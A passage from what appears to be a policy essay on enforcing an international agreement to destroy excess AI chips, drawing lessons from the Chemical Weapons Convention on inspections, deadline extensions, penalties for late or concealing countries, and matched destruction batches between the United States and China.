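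War and sanctions could delay inspections of chips, as they did in Libya and Syria. The OPCW evacuated its staff from Syria in March 2026 because of the security situation and suspended work there until it improved. Inspectors would also face missing records again, and a hidden crate of chips may be harder to find than a bomb factory.

Preparation could become a new bottleneck. If each site needed an inspection plan 270 days in advance, planning would take longer than destroying a million chips on ten lines. The parties should agree on one standard procedure before the first deadline and train inspectors while they are still negotiating.

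The greatest difference is in the owners' motives. Companies could keep earning money from their chips while they asked courts to block destruction, disputed their compensation or slowed the removal work. If a million H100s were destroyed over 42 days, and each ran at 40 percent of its maximum speed until its turn came, together they could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. An agreement should therefore require owners to switch off all the excess chips and disconnect them from power and networks on the first day. The Convention's ban on moving declared weapons served the same purpose, but a ban on moving chips would not be enough because they can do harm where they are.

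### Handling a late country

A five-year extension like the Convention's would be dangerous if the chips were still working. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, each chip could by the end do as much training work as 243 chips could at the start. A delay is much less serious for chips that inspectors have disconnected and sealed, so the rule could treat the two cases differently.

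| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Late, with the remaining chips sealed | Set a new date, require monthly reports and let other countries visit |
| Late, with the chips still running | Order an immediate shutdown and suspend permission to install new chips |
| Hidden chips found through the country's own report | Seal and destroy them, without a penalty |
| Hidden chips found by inspectors | Suspend the country's rights under the agreement and recount its whole stock |

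An extension should never let an owner turn sealed chips back on. The rule should also specify who can approve an extension. Members of the Convention had to improvise in 2011 because the treaty's longest extension was about to run out. An AI agreement could let its council extend a deadline repeatedly, by up to 90 days each time, as long as the chips remain sealed.

Rival countries could limit the damage from a delay by destroying their chips in small, matching batches. Suppose the United States and China each planned to destroy 90 percent of their chips in 18 batches, each 5 percent of the country's original stock. Neither would start its next batch until inspectors had certified the other's latest one. If one country stopped, the other would have destroyed at most one batch more. But either country could halt the whole process this way, so the excess chips should be switched off before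 the first batch.
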